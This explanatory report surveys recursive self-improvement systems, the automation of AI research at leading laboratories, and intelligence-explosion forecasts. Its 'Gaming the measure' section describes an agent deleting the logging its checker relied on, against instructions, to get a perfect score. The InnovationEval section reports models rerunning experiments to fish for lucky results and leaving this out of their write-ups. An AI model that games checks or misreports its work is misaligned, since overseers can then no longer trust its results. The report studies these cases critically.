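AlphaEvolve, which Google DeepMind released in 2025, comes closer to changing the model itself. It keeps a population of programs, each a possible solution to a problem. As *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale* (2025) explains, a language model alters some of the better programs to create new candidates, and an evaluator, usually written by the user, scores them.

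*Towards Scientific Intelligence* (2025), a survey of AI agents in science, lists data-centre scheduling, circuit design and matrix multiplication among the problems AlphaEvolve has worked on. Matrix multiplication takes up most of the computation in training a language model. AlphaEvolve runs on Google's Gemini models, and Google trains Gemini with some of the code AlphaEvolve has improved. This forms a loop, because faster code reduces the computing time needed to train the next Gemini, which can then propose better programs.

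The loop is weak, though. Each pass takes as long as Google needs to train a new model, and faster multiplication code makes a model more capable only if Google uses the saved computing time for more training or more experiments. The multiplication code also has a maximum speed, like the low-level code discussed earlier.

Setting up the evaluator can be hard work too. In *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (2026), a study of people using AlphaEvolve for mathematics, experts spent many months discovering which constraints and rewards would lead it to valid solutions. People must decide in detail what counts as success before the search can run by itself.

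In Andrej Karpathy's autoresearch, released in March 2026, an AI agent edits a single file that defines a small language model and how to train it. The agent trains the model for five minutes, then measures how well the model predicts text it wasn't trained on. The agent keeps the change if the score improves and undoes it otherwise. Karpathy wrote the agent's instructions, and the agent can't edit the code that calculates the score.

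VentureBeat reported that the agent completed 126 experiments in one night. In a two-day run, it tried about 700 changes to training code that Karpathy had already carefully tuned, and about 20 of them helped, according to the blog Data Science Dojo. Together, the helpful changes shortened the time needed to match GPT-2.

Finding 20 improvements that an expert had missed is impressive, but it isn't recursive self-improvement, because the small model being improved isn't the one doing the research. The researcher is no better at experiment 700 than it was at experiment 1. Critics quoted by Fortune (2026) said that Karpathy had largely rediscovered AutoML, a family of automated search methods that AI laboratories have used for years. The five-minute limit also favours changes that improve small models quickly, and these changes don't always work in large models.

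### Stronger successors

Several successors to the Darwin Gödel Machine appeared within about a year. *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026), another survey, describes the Huxley-Gödel Machine, which judges an agent partly by how well its descendants do. This suits the goal of self-improvement because an agent that codes well may not be good at producing better agents.

Earlier systems usually based each edit on one failed task. *Mendel Gödel Machine* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that can also compare how the same agent did on several tasks, or how two agents did on the same task. With a fixed model from the Qwen family, 24 edits raised its score on a 60-task subset of Polyglot from 50.8% to 93.2%. The Huxley-Gödel Machine reached 77.9% with the same budget.

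On 60 SWE-bench tasks, the Mendel system went from 41 solved (68.3%) to 47 (78.3%) and the Huxley system reached 44 (73.3%), so the two were only three tasks apart. The Polyglot results are also noisy. When Liu and colleagues removed only the comparison between agents, the Mendel system scored 74.6%, below the Huxley system with neither kind of comparison. They acknowledge that cost limited the number of independent runs. However, the gain over the original agent on Polyglot is much too large to be noise, and the evolved harness scored 96.9% on the full benchmark with a stronger model.

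In the Darwin Gödel Machine, people wrote the instructions for diagnosing failures, and no agent could change them. Other work lets agents edit the improvement procedure too. In *Hyperagents*, Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) put the part that solves tasks and the part that proposes changes into one program, and the agent can rewrite all of it. They had the agents predict whether conferences would accept research papers and design rewards for training simulated robots. The agents added a memory of earlier attempts and a way to track which changes had helped.

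The researchers then tested whether this had made the agents better improvers by moving them to a new task, grading solutions to Olympiad mathematics problems. The agents had 50 attempts to produce a good grader, with the improvement procedure held fixed. The experienced improvers reached a median accuracy of 63%, while the original improver stayed at 0%. Nearly all the benefit came from the part that proposes changes. This is the clearest evidence so far that such a system can get better at making improvements, but the original improver was easy to beat, because its first grader scored 0% only for failing to give answers in the required format.

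The advantage almost disappeared in a longer test. When both versions could keep modifying their improvement procedures for 200 iterations, the experienced agents reached 64% and those starting from scratch reached 61%, a difference that was not statistically significant. Zhang, Zhao and colleagues say their results do not establish self-accelerating improvement.

### Testing whether the loop ignites

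AIDE², a system from the company Weco AI, applies the same idea to agents that do AI research. In an eight-day run described in *Recursive self-improvement of AI research agents* (Srikanth, Zhao and colleagues, 2026), it proposed 99 rewrites of a research agent's harness and accepted seven, raising the agent's score from 0.703 to 0.778. Weco's own research agent, the product of two years of human work, scored 0.749. The final agent also matched or beat Weco's on four benchmarks not used in the selection, including one on weather forecasting.

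But a separate agent, Weco's own, proposed every rewrite during those eight days, using a more powerful language model than the rewritten agents used. The experiment therefore shows that an AI agent can improve a research agent considerably, but not that the improved agent is better at making further improvements.

Srikanth and colleagues tested this separately in what they call an ignition test. The best agent from the first half of the run proposed rewrites, and Weco's agent did the same in a parallel experiment. Each made three runs of 50 steps from the same starting point. The average final scores were 0.780 for the improved agent and 0.782 for Weco's. The improved agent got close to its final score in about 20 steps, compared with 40 for Weco's, but three runs are too few to show that it was really faster, and the researchers call the result inconclusive.

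The final scores are almost the same as the original run's 0.778, which suggests that all these runs were approaching a limit set by the tasks and the language model. As in *Hyperagents*, a better improver may have reached that limit sooner, but there is no sign that it got further.

Other experiments have let agents change a model's weights. In *RSI Arena* (2026), ten leading AI models each spent six days fine-tuning the same base model, choosing their own data and writing their own training code. Their recipes ended up similar. In *RSIGym* (2026), agents could change a model's training data, training settings and harness on a budget of $500 per benchmark. The best agent, Claude Opus 5, closed 48% of the gap between the starting scores and perfect scores on five benchmarks. In both experiments, the agents did part of an AI developer's job, but the models they improved did not take over the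 research afterwards.

### Why the gains level off

| System | What changes | Who sets the measure | Does it get better at making changes? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gödel machine | Any of its code | The user | Yes, if it can prove the benefit |
| Darwin Gödel Machine | An agent's harness | Benchmark designers | Probably, to some extent |
| AlphaEvolve | Solutions to set problems, including training code | The user | Only through a later Gemini |
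| Autoresearch | A small model's training code | Karpathy | No |
| Mendel Gödel Machine | An agent's harness | Benchmark designers | Not tested directly |
| Hyperagents | The harness and improvement procedure | The researchers | Yes, but with little lasting advantage |
| AIDE² | A research agent's harness | Weco AI | Inconclusive |

In most of these systems, the language model doesn't change. A harness can help a model use much more of its ability, for instance by letting it check its work or try again. *RSIAgent* (2026) reports that a self-improving harness around two open models raised their score on OSWorld, a test of computer use, from 72 to 79, about six points above GPT-6 Astra. But once a harness has fixed the obvious problems, further gains depend increasingly on the model. Ord expected this limit for agents that redesign only their own harness.

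The measure of success also stays fixed, which sets another limit on improvement. At 93% on a 60-task test, only about four tasks are left to solve. An agent could become much more capable, but its score would hardly rise, and the system would have little basis for choosing between new versions. A harder test would help, but someone would have to write it.

Small improvements are also expensive to detect. If an agent can solve half of all tasks of some kind, its score on a random 60 of them will usually fall between 37% and 63%. Measuring its ability to within one percentage point would take about 9,600 tasks. Testing an agent on 60 SWE-bench tasks cost about $350 in the Darwin Gödel Machine experiment, so testing it on 9,600 would cost about $56,000 at the same price. Detecting an improvement half as large takes four times as many tasks. Large early gains are therefore easy to recognise,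 but smaller, later ones become indistinguishable from random variation in scores unless the testing budget grows rapidly.

Noise can also give a worse agent a high score. Srikanth and colleagues point out that if AIDE² accepts such an agent, all later rewrites build on that mistake. The Darwin Gödel Machine's archive provides some protection, because the system can return to an older agent.

Zitong Yang, a computer scientist who wrote a doctoral thesis on self-improving AI, also sees checking as the main obstacle. Yang told Schlak (2026), in *Is It Really Possible That AI Will Soon Go “Foom”?*, that people still decide which part of the code an AI should improve, and that AI is not yet good enough at judging its own results. If an AI can't tell whether a change was good, the loop may stop after one round.

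### Gaming the measure

A system that searches for higher scores will also find ways to raise them without doing the job. Zhang, Hu and colleagues saw this when they changed the Darwin Gödel Machine's goal and scored its agents on how well they prevented Claude 3.5 Sonnet from inventing tool use. The model sometimes wrote out a tool call and its result, such as all the tests passing, without running the tool. The checking program put special markers in the log whenever an agent really used a tool, and treated the same markers in the model's own text as a sign of invention.

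One agent got a perfect score after only two modifications by removing the code that logged the markers the checker looked for, despite instructions to leave the markers alone. The model could still invent tool results, but the checker had nothing to find. Another agent made real progress and scored 1.67 out of 2, so the system ranked it below the agent that had removed the logging. The researchers had hidden the checking code from the agents, and found that this kind of gaming was more common when they didn't hide it.

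AIDE² has a better defence. An agent sees only a public score while it works on a task, but the system uses private scores on separate data to decide which agents to keep. Srikanth and colleagues then tested the agents on a new kind of task, writing faster code for graphics chips. They measured how often the code did well in an isolated speed test but lost its advantage in real training. This rate fell from 55% for the first agent to 32% for the last, compared with 39% for Weco's own agent. With only 38 cases, the gap between 32% and 39% is about three cases, but the fall from 55% is more substantial. The researchers can't say which rewrites caused it. They also didn't run a version without private scores, so it is unknown how much that safeguard contributed.

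If a system could rewrite its own test, the easiest way to raise its score would often be to make the test easier. Fixing the test makes it harder to game, but also limits the system to improving at what people have already decided to measure. Zhang, Zhao and colleagues kept the evaluation fixed in *Hyperagents* partly for safety, and they list this among the limits on how far their system can improve.

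Even a protected test may be less separate from the agent than its designers intend. During the AIDE² run, one task's scoring program crashed whenever a single test case failed. The final agent included a patch that prevented these crashes. The repair was legitimate and made the scores more accurate, but an agent that can repair its scoring program may also be able to tamper with it.

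## How much AI research is automated today

Programs that rewrite their own code have so far improved mainly at small, fixed tests. Building a leading AI model takes much broader work: writing code, running experiments that someone has already specified, and choosing which experiments to run and which problems to work on. By late 2026, AI wrote most of the code at leading laboratories and ran many of the experiments. It had also begun to choose experiments, with mixed results, but people still chose nearly all the problems.

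Most of the evidence comes from Anthropic and OpenAI, which each decide what to publish about themselves. METR has had unusually good access to Anthropic, and its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) is the source of the estimate that Anthropic's pace had doubled in a year. Anthropic said the evidence it redacted could help other developers. METR adds that much of this evidence has several plausible interpretations, so publishing it might not have settled the matter.

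### Writing code

Claude wrote more than 80% of the code that Anthropic merged in May 2026, up from a few per cent before February 2025, when the company released an early version of its coding agent, Claude Code. Anthropic considers the figure conservative because its tracking misses some of Claude's work and the remaining lines include code that other software generated. The company's leaders have put the share at 90% or more, but they also count scripts and experimental code.

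The typical Anthropic engineer merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. Output per engineer had been flat for the company's first four years. It began to climb in 2025, when Claude could run code as well as suggest it, and climbed faster in 2026, when agents started working alone for longer. Anthropic calls the eightfold figure "almost certainly an overstatement" of the gain in productivity, since it measures lines of code but not their quality.

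The quality of Claude's code seems to have held up. Anthropic's staff don't all agree, but many thought it was worse than their colleagues' code in late 2025 and about as good by May 2026. On the most open-ended coding tasks, Claude's success rate rose 50 percentage points in six months, to 76% in May. However, another copy of Claude grades whether each session succeeded, and the mix of tasks changes from month to month.

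In March 2026, Anthropic asked 130 people in its research teams how much more they produced with Claude Mythos Preview, its best model at the time, than they would have without AI. The median answer was about four times as much. Anthropic thinks the true figure was somewhat lower, partly because METR has found that developers can overestimate how much AI helps them. METR (2026) had already criticised a staff survey in Anthropic's February risk report for its sample size, framing and coarse questions. METR's own survey of technical workers, which Cunningham and colleagues cite, found self-reported gains of between 1.4 and 2 times. Both results could be accurate, since METR's respondents did not all work at AI laboratories, but a fourfold gain is at the high end of the evidence.

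### Why more code need not mean more progress

OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), an account of how the company's own researchers use AI, points out that the amount of code a team writes is easy to measure but has an uncertain relationship to research progress. One reason is that coding is only part of an engineer's job. If coding takes up half of each project, making it eight times faster lets the engineer finish about 1.8 times as many projects, and even instant coding would only double the number.

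Thomas Kwa, a researcher at METR, has applied this reasoning to Anthropic's eightfold increase, although some of Kwa's colleagues disagree with the assumptions. If every piece of code needed a fixed amount of other work, faster coding could raise code output only up to a limit, which is a doubling in the example above. An eightfold rise therefore suggests that something else changed too. AI may have sped up design and review, or engineers may have started writing code that previously took too long to be worthwhile.

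Anthropic gives a good example of such extra code. In April 2026, Claude made more than 800 fixes that cut one class of errors by a factor of a thousand. The engineer in charge estimated that the work would have taken a person four years. But Anthropic would probably never have given an engineer four years for this, which suggests that the fixes, though useful, were worth less to the company than four years of an engineer's ordinary work.

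Speeding up one step of research can also create a backlog at the next. Anthropic found that human code review became a bottleneck as agents wrote more code, and that its staff now had far more ideas, tools and simulations than they could follow up. Automated review helps a little. Anthropic tested its automated reviewer on past changes and found that it would have caught about a third of the bugs behind earlier incidents on the company's website.

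The number of experiments per active experimenter at OpenAI reached a record in August 2026, but OpenAI's compute had also grown a great deal, so AI agents may account for only part of the increase. OpenAI expects the tasks that are hardest to automate to take up a growing share of researchers' time and become the main bottlenecks.

### Running specified experiments

AI does best when someone else has set the goal and a computer can check the result. Each time Anthropic releases a model, it asks the model to make code that trains a small AI run as fast as possible while still passing a set of correctness checks. In May 2025, Claude Opus 4 made the code about 3 times faster on average. By April 2026, Mythos Preview made it about 52 times faster. Anthropic says a skilled researcher would need four to eight hours to make it 4 times faster.

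The 52-fold figure depends heavily on how inefficient the original code was, and Anthropic warns against treating it as a real speed-up in training. The improvement from 3-fold to 52-fold on the same task is better evidence. The comparison with people is less clear, because it doesn't show how far a researcher would get in a week.

A randomised experiment gives a better idea of what stronger models add to human work. In METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), participants had eight hours to speed up a program that fine-tunes a model. METR randomly assigned them either Claude Fable 5 or the older Claude Opus 4.6. Participants using Fable 5 took about 4.4 hours to match what those using Opus 4.6 achieved in eight, a 1.8-fold speed-up. Without random assignment, more skilled researchers might have chosen the newer model and made it look more useful. But this was a pilot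 with a single task, and AI is well suited to optimising a program's running time.

A pre-release evaluation by METR (2026) found Claude Mythos 5.2 substantially better than Fable 5.1 at tasks with checkable results, mainly because it did well at speeding up the training of NanoGPT. METR was uncertain, but thought it unlikely that the model could fully automate AI research and development. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reports that the relevant abilities are getting harder to measure as they improve. METR had judged, for example, that Mythos Preview could work for at least 16 hours on a task, close to the limit of what its existing tasks could measure.

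Performance still varies greatly between tasks that sound alike. Udinmwen (2026) writes in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* that OpenAI reported in November that its agents succeeded at 79% of tasks that involved checking on training runs, but failed 75% of the complex coding tasks for running models. Cunningham and colleagues describe a similar split in the test results companies publish with new models. The models generally beat people given 8 to 40 hours to optimise something, but often fail at complex debugging.

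### Choosing experiments

Choosing the next experiment is harder to test, because nobody knows in advance which choice is right. Anthropic therefore looked back at real research sessions and found 129 moments when a researcher working with Claude on an open-ended problem made a choice that proved wrong. It showed several Claude models the work up to each moment and asked what they would do next. A separate copy of Claude, which could see how the session had ended, then judged whether the model or the researcher had made the better choice.

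Anthropic compared models' suggestions for the next research step with the researcher's own choice, using moments selected because the researcher had chosen badly. The judge preferred the suggestion from Claude Opus 4.5, the best model in November 2025, in 51% of cases (about 66). In April 2026, Mythos Preview's suggestion was preferred in 64% (about 83). To check that the judge didn't simply favour AI, Anthropic repeated the test on 127 moments when the researcher's next step was already strong. There, the judge preferred the models' suggestions only about 20% of the time.

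The two results together imply that a model would beat the researcher on most steps only if more than about two-thirds of the researcher's steps were wrong turns. A second opinion from Claude could still be very useful if the researcher could tell when to follow it.

Anthropic has also let agents choose a whole series of experiments. The agents studied whether a weak model can reliably supervise a stronger one, which stands in for the problem of people supervising AI more capable than they are. The score was how much they closed the gap between the weak model's performance and that of the strong model trained on correct answers. Two human researchers closed 23% of this gap in about a week. A group of Claude agents closed 97% in 800 hours of combined work, using about $18,000 of compute.

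Two people working 40-hour weeks put in 80 hours, a tenth of the agents' total. The result therefore doesn't show that one agent is a better researcher than one person, though the comparison still seems fair because cheap extra labour is one of the main benefits of automation. People also helped the agents by choosing the problem and writing the scoring rules, and Anthropic explains in a separate technical account that each of nine parallel agents started with a different research direction.

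The agents' result did not transfer cleanly to models of the size Anthropic sells. This is the most important limitation, because recursive self-improvement requires a new method to work on the next model as well as in the experiment that produced it.

Epoch AI ran a similar test with a harder standard, and the agents did much worse. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes InnovationEval, a test in which an agent has to invent a training method, which is then compared with one that human researchers recently published. In the published method, SDPO, a model teaches itself from its earlier mistakes. The first two models tested, Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, had not seen the SDPO paper. Each had 3,000 hours on an AI chip and no internet access, and had to beat a strong existing method.

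Neither came close to SDPO. Sol's method achieved 35% of SDPO's gain on a generous reading, but it made training much slower. At equal running times, the part of the method that followed the rules achieved only 15% of the gain, and even that seems to have come from copying earlier techniques. Fable 5's method brought no improvement.

Both models also made their results look better than they were by repeating almost identical training runs so that some would score well by luck. Fable 5 described its own reruns as "purely to fish for better checkpoints" (saved versions of the model being trained). Fable 5's final write-up mentioned the reruns only in passing, and Sol's didn't mention its reruns at all. Owen and Bye had to check every result by hand, which uses up some of the time an automated researcher is supposed to save.

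Knowing the published method was not enough for models to succeed either. Newer models, GPT-6 Astra and Fable 5.1, had probably seen the SDPO paper in training. Astra got the best score with a partial copy of the method, while Fable 5.1 tried to rebuild it but gave up after several failed experiments. Fable 5 also fell short when Epoch AI gave it the paper's text. Given the paper, much of the task is running a specified experiment, so these results are a reason for caution about automating that kind of work too.

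InnovationEval has used only one human method so far, SDPO, and it sets a high standard because published methods are the ideas that worked. Many human teams would have found nothing as good in the same 3,000 hours. Giving several teams the same task and budget would be a fairer comparison. It would also help explain why agents did so much better in Anthropic's project, where researchers had tuned four simple methods from earlier papers as baselines. That project may just have had more easy improvements left to find. Owen and Bye think recent models did far better than models from a year earlier would have.

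### Choosing problems

OpenAI has sorted its coding agents' output by type of research work. The agents did more of every type between January and August 2026. Most of their output in January was code, and help with technical problems and experiment monitoring then grew quickly. High-level planning remained a tiny share throughout.

This might only mean that researchers like choosing problems and don't ask for help with it. Anthropic's account suggests that Claude is also worse at choosing problems. New employees there carry out tasks that others specify, more experienced ones receive a goal and work out the method, and the most senior decide what is worth working on. Claude can already work out the method for an engineering problem, but Anthropic reports that large gaps remain in its ability to choose goals.

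Anthropic says people are also still better at judging which results to trust and when an approach is a dead end. But its account includes no direct test of choosing problems, so there is less evidence here than for the other kinds of work.

Coming up with ideas seems to be easier for AI. Cunningham and colleagues cite a study by Si and colleagues (2025), in which AI-generated research ideas were rated highly compared with human ones. A highly rated idea can still fail when someone tries it. Cunningham and colleagues also cite Trehan and Chopra (2026), who found weaknesses in both judgement and execution when AI attempted whole research projects.

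Favaro and Clark argue that breakthroughs like the Transformer arrive years apart, and that most AI progress comes from enlarging a system, seeing what breaks and fixing it. Claude is already good at this kind of work. If people only have to set the direction, each researcher can steer far more work than before. Favaro and Clark think this would produce compounding acceleration even if Claude never developed good research judgement.

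The last step doesn't follow automatically, because a fixed human share of the work also limits the speed-up. For the speed-up to keep compounding, AI would have to take over more of the remaining decisions or help people make each one faster. Favaro and Clark regard the 64% result as an early sign that AI's judgement is improving, but that test was about the next step in a project a person had already chosen.

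### OpenAI's automated research intern

In October 2025, OpenAI chief executive Sam Altman said it was "plausible" that the company would have an intern-level AI research assistant by September 2026 and "a legitimate AI researcher" by March 2028, according to Ammon News' *OpenAI says it reached its goal of creating an automated research intern* (2026). On 6 September 2026, OpenAI announced that, by its own measurements, it had met the first target. It defined a research intern as a system that carries out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days.

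The definition sets no required success rate and no limit on human direction, and OpenAI's figures suggest that agents still needed a good deal of direction. Over the previous six months, people had stepped in at least once during more than half of the four-to-eight-hour tasks that agents completed successfully. In November, OpenAI reported that agents completed 46% of two-to-four-hour tasks without human help. An intern who needs correction during a day's work can still be useful, so the claim is defensible. But agents would have missed a target that required reliable, independent work over several days.

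There is less doubt that OpenAI's researchers rely on agents. Until June 2026, its agents ran for less total time than its research staff worked. By mid-August, agents ran for 3.1 eight-hour days for every day of human work. The median researcher used more than $600 of AI a day at the prices OpenAI charges customers, and the top tenth used more than $7,000. Udinmwen reports daily use of up to $23,000 by November.

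These figures measure effort, and an agent can run all night without achieving anything. OpenAI's researchers now ask one another for less help, which is better evidence that agents save work. Posts to one of the main internal channels for technical support declined during 2026. Several teams that held regular help sessions noticed falling attendance, and one team ended its sessions to work on other improvements. Unlike a survey, this evidence doesn't require anyone to estimate their own productivity.

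### Is the loop strong enough to accelerate?

By Cunningham and colleagues' estimate, self-sustaining acceleration requires each extra point on the Epoch Capabilities Index to raise research productivity by about 15%, and the recent figure is about 9%. In simplified form, the condition behind the threshold is

returns to research × research boost per point × points gained from efficiency > 1

The "research boost" is the proportional increase in total research effort, including staff, chips for experiments and AI labour, when AI improves by one point. The last term is the number of points AI gains when algorithmic efficiency rises by a factor of e (about 2.7).

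Cunningham and colleagues assume that the returns to research are 1. They also assume that efficiency triples each year and that research effort has done the same, based on estimates of the growth in laboratories' staff and the world's chips. They estimate the last term at 6.5 by comparing models trained with different amounts of compute. At that value, doubling training compute adds about 4.5 points, and they assume that doubling algorithmic efficiency does too.

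If efficiency rises by 1%, AI gains 0.065 points. With returns to research of 1, progress accelerates only if that gain raises research effort by more than 1%, so each full point must raise it by more than 1% ÷ 0.065, or about 15%.

The 9% estimate comes from a much rougher calculation. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points above Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic released with Claude Code in February 2025. Cunningham and colleagues assume that AI gave engineers no clear benefit at that time, since one influential trial had found that it slowed programmers down. They then take the fourfold gain that Anthropic's staff later reported and spread it over the 16 points, which gives a compounded gain of about 9% per point.

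Small changes to these assumptions can change either figure a lot. The table changes one assumption at a time. The efficiency growth rates of 10 and 2.5 come from other studies that Cunningham and colleagues cite, and the other changes are illustrations.

| Assumption | Threshold per point | Estimated boost per point |
|---|---|---|
| Original calculation | 15% | 9% |
| Efficiency grows 10-fold a year | 7% | 9% |
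| Efficiency grows 2.5-fold a year | 18% | 9% |
| Research effort grows 5-fold a year | 23% | 9% |
| Staff produce twice as much, not four times | 15% | 4% |
| Labour has a one-third weight in research | 15% | 3% |

If software progress is tenfold a year, as Anson Ho of Epoch AI thinks, even the original 9% is above the threshold. But research effort may now be growing much faster than threefold a year. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research compute used to run coding agents had grown 100-fold in six months. If progress takes that much more effort, the returns to research are lower, and each point of capability has to help more to reach the threshold.

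The 9% is more likely to be too high than too low as an average. It is based on a self-estimate that Cunningham and colleagues call very likely an overestimate. It also depends on counting a fourfold gain in what people produce as a fourfold gain in research effort, although research also needs chips for experiments. If labour has the one-third weight that Ho and Whitfill suggest, research effort rises only about 1.6-fold. The survey and the index scores also refer to different models, since the staff were describing Mythos Preview and the 16 points run up to Opus 4.8.

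But if the boost is rising, as Cunningham and colleagues believe, an average over more than a year is a poor guide to its current size. If it rose steadily from zero over the 16 points, the latest point would be worth about twice the average, or 17%, which is just above the threshold. If staff really produced only twice as much, the latest point would instead be worth about 9%, well below the threshold. The conclusion that acceleration has not begun is therefore reasonable but weakly supported.

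Cunningham and colleagues would prefer a randomised trial of how much research improves when researchers get a more capable model. METR's pilot with Fable 5 and Opus 4.6 is a small step towards one. If the two models were less than about four points apart on the index, a 1.8-fold speed-up would mean a gain of more than 15% per point. That figure would apply only to researchers' time on one task that suits AI. A useful estimate would also need trials on debugging, choosing experiments and other work that AI still does badly.

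## Forecasts of how fast and how far the loop would run

AI already speeds up research at leading laboratories, but people still direct the work. To forecast a takeoff, one has to estimate how much faster progress would become when AI took over the research completely, whether the pace would then rise or fall, and how much further software could improve before reaching its limit.

Davidson and Houlden built a forecast of this kind in August 2025. They imagine an AI company that replaces each human researcher with 30 equally capable AI systems, each thinking 30 times as fast, which gives it 900 times as much research labour. The company's stock of chips stays fixed, and nobody pauses the work to understand it or check that it is safe. Their forecast starts on the day these systems start work, and they don't predict when that will be.

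### The initial speed-up and the returns

In the simplest of several estimates, Davidson and Houlden calculate that 900 times the labour would make software progress about 15 times faster. The gain is smaller than the increase in labour because research also needs experiments and because researchers duplicate each other's work. The estimate gives labour half the weight in research and chips the other half. Researchers who think 30 times as fast therefore multiply the pace by 30^0.5, or about 5.5. Having 30 times as many of them multiplies it by only 30^0.3, or about 2.8, because of the duplicated work.

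Other methods produce different estimates. In a survey that Davidson and Houlden cite, five AI researchers estimated the effect on AI progress as a whole, and their average answer implies that software progress would become 10 times faster. When the same researchers estimated each source of the speed-up separately, their answers implied 28 times. Davidson and Houlden settle on a range of 2 to 32, with a median of 8. They chose cautiously, partly because weaker AI systems will already have made the easiest improvements by then.

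In their model, what happens next depends on the returns to research, r. Each doubling of software takes 2^(0.3 × (1/r − 1)) times as long as the one before, so the doublings get quicker if r is above 1. They put r between 0.4 and 3.6, with a median of 1.2. They start from the estimate of 1.4 for computer vision, raise it to about 4, and then lower it to 1.2. Their reasons are much the same as those in Forethought's earlier report, with a further allowance for discoveries becoming harder to make by 2030. Each of these adjustments is larger than the gap between 1.2 and the threshold of 1.

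They also assume that r falls steadily as software improves and reaches 0 at the ceiling. If r starts at 1.2, it drops below 1 after one-sixth of the distance to the ceiling. On the median values, progress therefore speeds up to only about 1.3 times its pace at the handover before slowing.

### The ceiling on software progress

Any given hardware must limit what software can achieve, since no program could make a pocket calculator think like an expert. Davidson and Houlden estimate how far away that limit is by using the human brain as a halfway mark.

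A person's brain performs roughly 10^24 operations in a lifetime of learning. They suppose that training the first fully automated researcher will take about 10^28. This leaves room for a 10,000-fold gain in efficiency (four orders of magnitude) before AI learns as efficiently as a person, and they allow for anything from two to six orders of magnitude.

They then list ways in which a machine could learn more efficiently than a brain:

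- A brain gets very little data for its size, because people don't live long enough to gather more (a factor of 10 to 100,000).
- Most of what a person learns has nothing to do with AI research (3 to 10).
- Teaching material could be much better (3 to 300).
- Software is free of some physical constraints on the brain, such as slow signals between distant regions (3 to 100).
- Better learning algorithms, the best of human genetic variation and faster communication between copies could each add a factor of 3 or more.

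Together, these gains multiply to between 4 and 14 orders of magnitude. Davidson and Houlden cut the top figure to 10 because some gains may overlap. Adding the two stages puts the ceiling 6 to 16 orders of magnitude above the first automated researcher. Effective compute, which combines training compute with algorithmic efficiency, has recently grown about tenfold a year, so they treat that range as 6 to 16 years of progress at the recent rate.

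This is the most speculative part of the forecast. The largest factor on the list comes from taking a rule about the best balance of data and model size and applying it to the brain, though the forecasters accept that the brain may follow a quite different rule. The range also goes far beyond past efficiency gains, as even the 700-fold gain since GPT-2 is less than three orders of magnitude.

### What the simulation gives

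Davidson and Houlden ran the model many times with values drawn at random from these ranges.

| Progress, at the recent rate | Within one year | Within four months |
|---|---|---|
| At least 3 years' worth | 57% | 41% |
| At least 10 years' worth | 18% | 12% |

They round the first column to about 60% and 20%. About three years passed between GPT-2 and ChatGPT, and again between ChatGPT and OpenAI's reasoning model o3. A "year's worth" of progress includes the recent gains from using more chips. Since Davidson and Houlden attribute half of recent progress to software, an AI with no additional chips would have to make six years' worth of software progress to match three years of overall progress.

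They don't rank their inputs, but changing one at a time in their equations gives a rough comparison. The next table shows how many years' worth of progress each change would produce in the first year, with the other inputs held at their medians.

| Input | At its lowest | At its median | At its highest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Initial speed-up (2, 8, 32) | 1.1 | 4.3 | 6.5 |
| Returns to research, r (0.4, 1.2, 3.6) | 0.9 | 4.3 | 11 |
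| Ceiling, in years of progress (6, 11, 16) | 3.3 | 4.3 | 5.1 |

The returns to research matter most. At the lowest value, AI would advance slightly more slowly than it does now, despite the 900-fold increase in labour. At the highest, it would reach the ceiling within the year.

The 60% figure depends heavily on the initial speed-up, because a sixfold speed-up that lasted a year would bring three years' worth of progress without any acceleration. Someone who doubts that r is above 1 could therefore still accept a figure close to 60%. Ten years' worth in one year is a much stronger claim. It would require either acceleration or a steady 20-fold speed-up, and in both cases the ceiling would have to be at least ten years' worth of progress away. Thirty years' worth would require software to improve by 30 orders of magnitude. That is far above the forecast's highest ceiling, so researchers would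 have to find a radically different kind of AI.

The estimated chance of ten years' worth of progress in one year also depends on how the scenario begins. In a second version, Davidson and Houlden assume that AI takes over the research gradually over five years, and they start the scenario earlier, when the returns are higher and the ceiling is further away. The chance of three years' worth of progress in one year hardly changes, at 59%, but the chance of ten years' worth rises to 32%. They say that their overall conclusion survives, which is fair for the three-year figure but overstates how well the ten-year figure holds up.

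Davidson and Houlden call the model a back-of-the-envelope calculation and write that "we don't put much faith in the specific numbers." They single out the ceiling as especially uncertain. The model also assumes an elasticity of substitution of 1 between labour and compute. If experiments limit research more tightly than this assumes, progress would slow sooner.

### Slower forecasts

Ege Erdil, a Google DeepMind researcher who co-wrote *Estimating Idea Production*, is more sceptical of the loop. In a November 2026 podcast discussion, *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (Patel, 2026), Erdil put the chance of a software-driven explosion within three years at 10–20%. The host, Dwarkesh Patel, summarised this as about a 20% chance of an intelligence explosion before 2029 that makes AI more competent than any human expert. Erdil's median date for full automation is 2040. The other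 guest, Daniel Kokotajlo of the forecasting group AI Futures Project, put the chance of such an explosion above 50%.

Erdil objects that too little evidence supports a loop that keeps going for many orders of magnitude on a fixed supply of chips and data, but doesn't claim to have shown that the loop will fizzle out. According to Davidson and Houlden, Erdil and Matthew Barnett doubted in 2025 that it would last for more than one order of magnitude. One order of magnitude would be about a year's worth of progress at the recent rate.

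Erdil's estimate of 10–20% is closer to the results of Davidson and Houlden's simulation than it looks. His estimate is for something like ten years of progress in six months. Davidson and Houlden give 12% to ten years of progress in four months and 18% to ten years of progress in a year, but they assume that AI has already taken over the research. Erdil's estimate also has to account for the chance that AI doesn't take over the research in time.

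The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) gives much later dates, but for a different milestone. In April and May 2026, the institute asked a large panel when AI would outperform 90th-percentile professionals at almost all the tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation, at no more than five times the cost of human labour. The median expert saw an 80% chance that most of the panel would agree, before 2100, that such AI exists. Assuming they do, the median date was 2050, with a 25% chance by 2039. The superforecasters, who have outstanding records in forecasting competitions, gave a median of 2047.

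The experts' answers imply roughly a 20% chance by 2039 and 40% by 2050. These dates suggest that most of the panel doesn't expect the loop to start soon and run far, since someone who did would be unlikely to choose 2050. The evidence is indirect, because AI could automate AI research years before it could do the work of every lawyer and accountant, and the research might speed up a great deal in between.

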